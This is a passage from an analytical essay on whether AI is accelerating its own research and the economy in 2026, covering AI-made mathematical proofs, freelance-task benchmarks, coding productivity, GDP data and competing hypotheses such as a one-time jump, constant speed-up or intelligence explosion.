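Something other than automated research can also cause a lasting change in the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI compared four measures of AI progress with straight-line trends starting in 2023 and found that three had clearly sped up. The best fit used separate lines for ordinary models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary ones. Several other curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact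 rate is uncertain, but the finding suggests that a new way of training can raise the pace by as much as METR estimated.

A constant speed-up would still require AI to contribute more every year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the doubling. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Capability depends on both training compute and software, and training compute did not grow faster than before, so software must have improved two to three times as fast. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, doubling the pace of software progress takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the amount of labor needed further. Cotra guesses that AI now has to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

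That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, but the staff answered with emoji reactions in informal polls, and METR treats their answers as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Under the equation for ideas, research labor would have to grow 2.4 × 2.4, or about 5.8-fold, a year to keep software improving at twice the old rate. If hiring continues as before, AI must multiply what each person gets done by another 2.4 every year just to maintain that doubled rate. A company's research could therefore become more and more automated without progress accelerating any further. If AI's contribution stopped growing, progress would slow down again.

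### Famous proofs and freelance work

Parts of 2026 looked somewhat like the "superintelligence only" case, in which a machine does nothing but mathematics. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

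Some of the results concern computing itself. OpenAI's AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. If those problems are as hard as most experts believe, this limits any machine, however intelligent. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof invents a completely new construction. This is some evidence against the view that AI only recombines what people have given it, though a new construction within an existing theory is a smaller step than a new theory.

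OpenAI also proved that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*. Decades of human work had brought the exponent down only to about 2.37. AI systems do a great deal of matrix multiplication, but this result may not speed them up and so contribute to the loop that Good described. The exponent describes how the work grows as matrices become enormous, and a method with a lower exponent can be slower at the sizes people actually use.

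AI is much less impressive at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for two other leading models. The top score rose very fast over those thirteen months, but the best model still falls short on nearly three projects in five, so a client has to check all of its work.

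If the index were a fair sample of all work, the 41.3% figure would leave people with 59% of the tasks. Under the weak-link formula, output could then rise by a factor of at most 1.7 if tasks can't substitute for one another, or 2.9 if σ is one half. Even a 1.7-fold rise would be a big change, but both figures are upper limits, and the index overstates the share of all work AI can do because it leaves out physical work.

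A plausible explanation for the gap between the proofs and the freelance projects is that a computer can check a formal proof, so AI can try a huge number of approaches and learn from every failure, whereas only the client can judge whether an animation suits them. Superhuman mathematics is therefore weak evidence that AI will soon master work that a computer can't check. AI research includes both kinds of work. Running a benchmark is easy to automate, but deciding which of a thousand ideas deserves a month of computing power takes judgment.

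Mathematicians already feel the effects. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), and about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. So superhuman work in one field can disrupt it within months. To remake society, that work has to spread to fields that employ far more people, or produce results that those fields can use.

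### More code than products

Programming employs many more people, and AI has changed it more than almost any other job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code was no worse, but weaker evidence that the code was worth twice as much, since developers told to produce more changes can also split their work into smaller ones.

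MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that in Demirer, Musolff and Yang's data, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

A simple bottleneck could produce such numbers. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest, such as testing and deciding what to build, takes as long as before. Coding 2.8 times as fast then yields 30% more releases. This bottleneck doesn't explain the missing downloads, but users' limited time and attention could. Some of the new software may also be useful to only a few people, who can benefit from it without adding much to download counts.

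The same thing seems to happen inside Anthropic. The company reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024 (discussed in Kwa, 2026), but this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. A survey of AI users by METR (2026) gives one reason such gains can be misleading. People with AI take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing, so their speed rises more than the value of their work.

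### GDP, profits and business use

The effect on the whole economy is smaller still. Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centers has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The investment boom is one of the largest in peacetime, but most of the money goes to imports. Including the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%, roughly four months of ordinary growth. Furman considers the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

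Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that a quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), Gallup found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 37% of companies saw any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

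Spending on AI has grown much faster than its measured benefits. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put the revenue growth of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue then grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Over a full year, the second-quarter rate would mean 35-fold growth and the third-quarter rate less than fivefold, so a projection from the spring figures would have been far too high by the fall.

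None of this is a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. New ways of working show up slowly in productivity statistics, but an effect that large would be very hard to miss.

### Slow institutions or missing AGI

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, attribute the gap between AI's abilities and its effects to the limited speed at which people and organizations can change. They accept that advanced AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think this limit will determine how fast society changes more than AI's abilities will. They reject the view that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles, which they call technological determinism. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, relays their example from medicine: AI may speed up drug discovery, while clinical trials still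 take years unless someone redesigns them.

Their position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal". They now also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence.

The figures fit this reading well. Many firms have access to the same models, yet most businesses don't use them, and companies produce code faster than they can turn it into products. But the figures would look much the same if the models weren't good enough. A company that refuses to hand its projects to an AI that fails at three in five of them is making a sensible choice, and reforming its procedures would not change that. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to find jobs that AI already does as well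 and as cheaply as people, and measure how long employers take to switch.

People who expect a transformation give the second explanation. Today's AI is not AGI by the definition used here, and the calculations by Binder and by Erdil and Besiroglu assume AGI. In the weak-link models, growth can stay ordinary until machines take over the last tasks, so ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't contradict them. This defense is sound, but people who say AGI has already arrived, as Huang does, can't use it. If they are right, the economic data test the claim that AGI quickly transforms society, and so far the data count against it.

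Supporters could also use this defense to explain away any disappointing result, since someone can always find a task that AI does badly. They should say in advance what would count as the arrival of human-level AI. A reasonable threshold might be a score of 95% on the Remote Labor Index for less than the freelancers' fees, and a similar result for physical jobs. If years then passed without unusual growth, they would have to give up the claim or explain what else was missing.

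### What each hypothesis predicts

The hypotheses about research are rivals. The last two rows concern society, and either could be true whichever of the first three is.

| Hypothesis | What should happen next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One-time jump in AI research | Anthropic's index returns to about its pace before October 2025 | Another year at twice that pace or more |
| Constant speed-up | The index keeps rising about twice as fast as before, while AI does more and more of the research | The pace climbs well beyond double, or falls back |
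| Intelligence explosion | The pace keeps rising, and each generation of AI takes less time to produce the next | AI does nearly all the research, and the pace stays flat |
| Institutions set the pace | Abilities rise much faster than productivity, and firms that reorganize gain first | Output surges although laws and organizations have hardly changed |
| Transformative AGI, still to come | Fairly ordinary growth until AI can do nearly all work cheaply, then a rush to build machines and factories | AI passes an agreed mark for AGI, and a decade later growth is still ordinary |

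The arrival of an AI that outperforms human AI researchers would not decide between the second and third rows. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. If the recent pace continues, they extrapolate that this will happen before the end of 2027. Their fuller model, in which automation speeds up further research, gives a median of February 2027 when it is required to match METR's estimate. The two dates are less than a year apart. The new forecasts should also be treated with caution, because even the most aggressive of their earlier ones gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November 2026.

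A fall in the measured pace could also be misleading. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming saturated, and a model that already solves nearly every task has little room to improve its score. Companies might also slow down on purpose. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Amodei urged the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. If companies did that, progress could slow even though the feedback was as strong as ever.

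Binder's expansion would show first in the output of machinery and metals, which doubles within months in his model, well before most people own anything new. The economists who forecast 3.5% growth even with very capable AI would expect no such surge. Neither forecast can be properly tested until AI can do the work.
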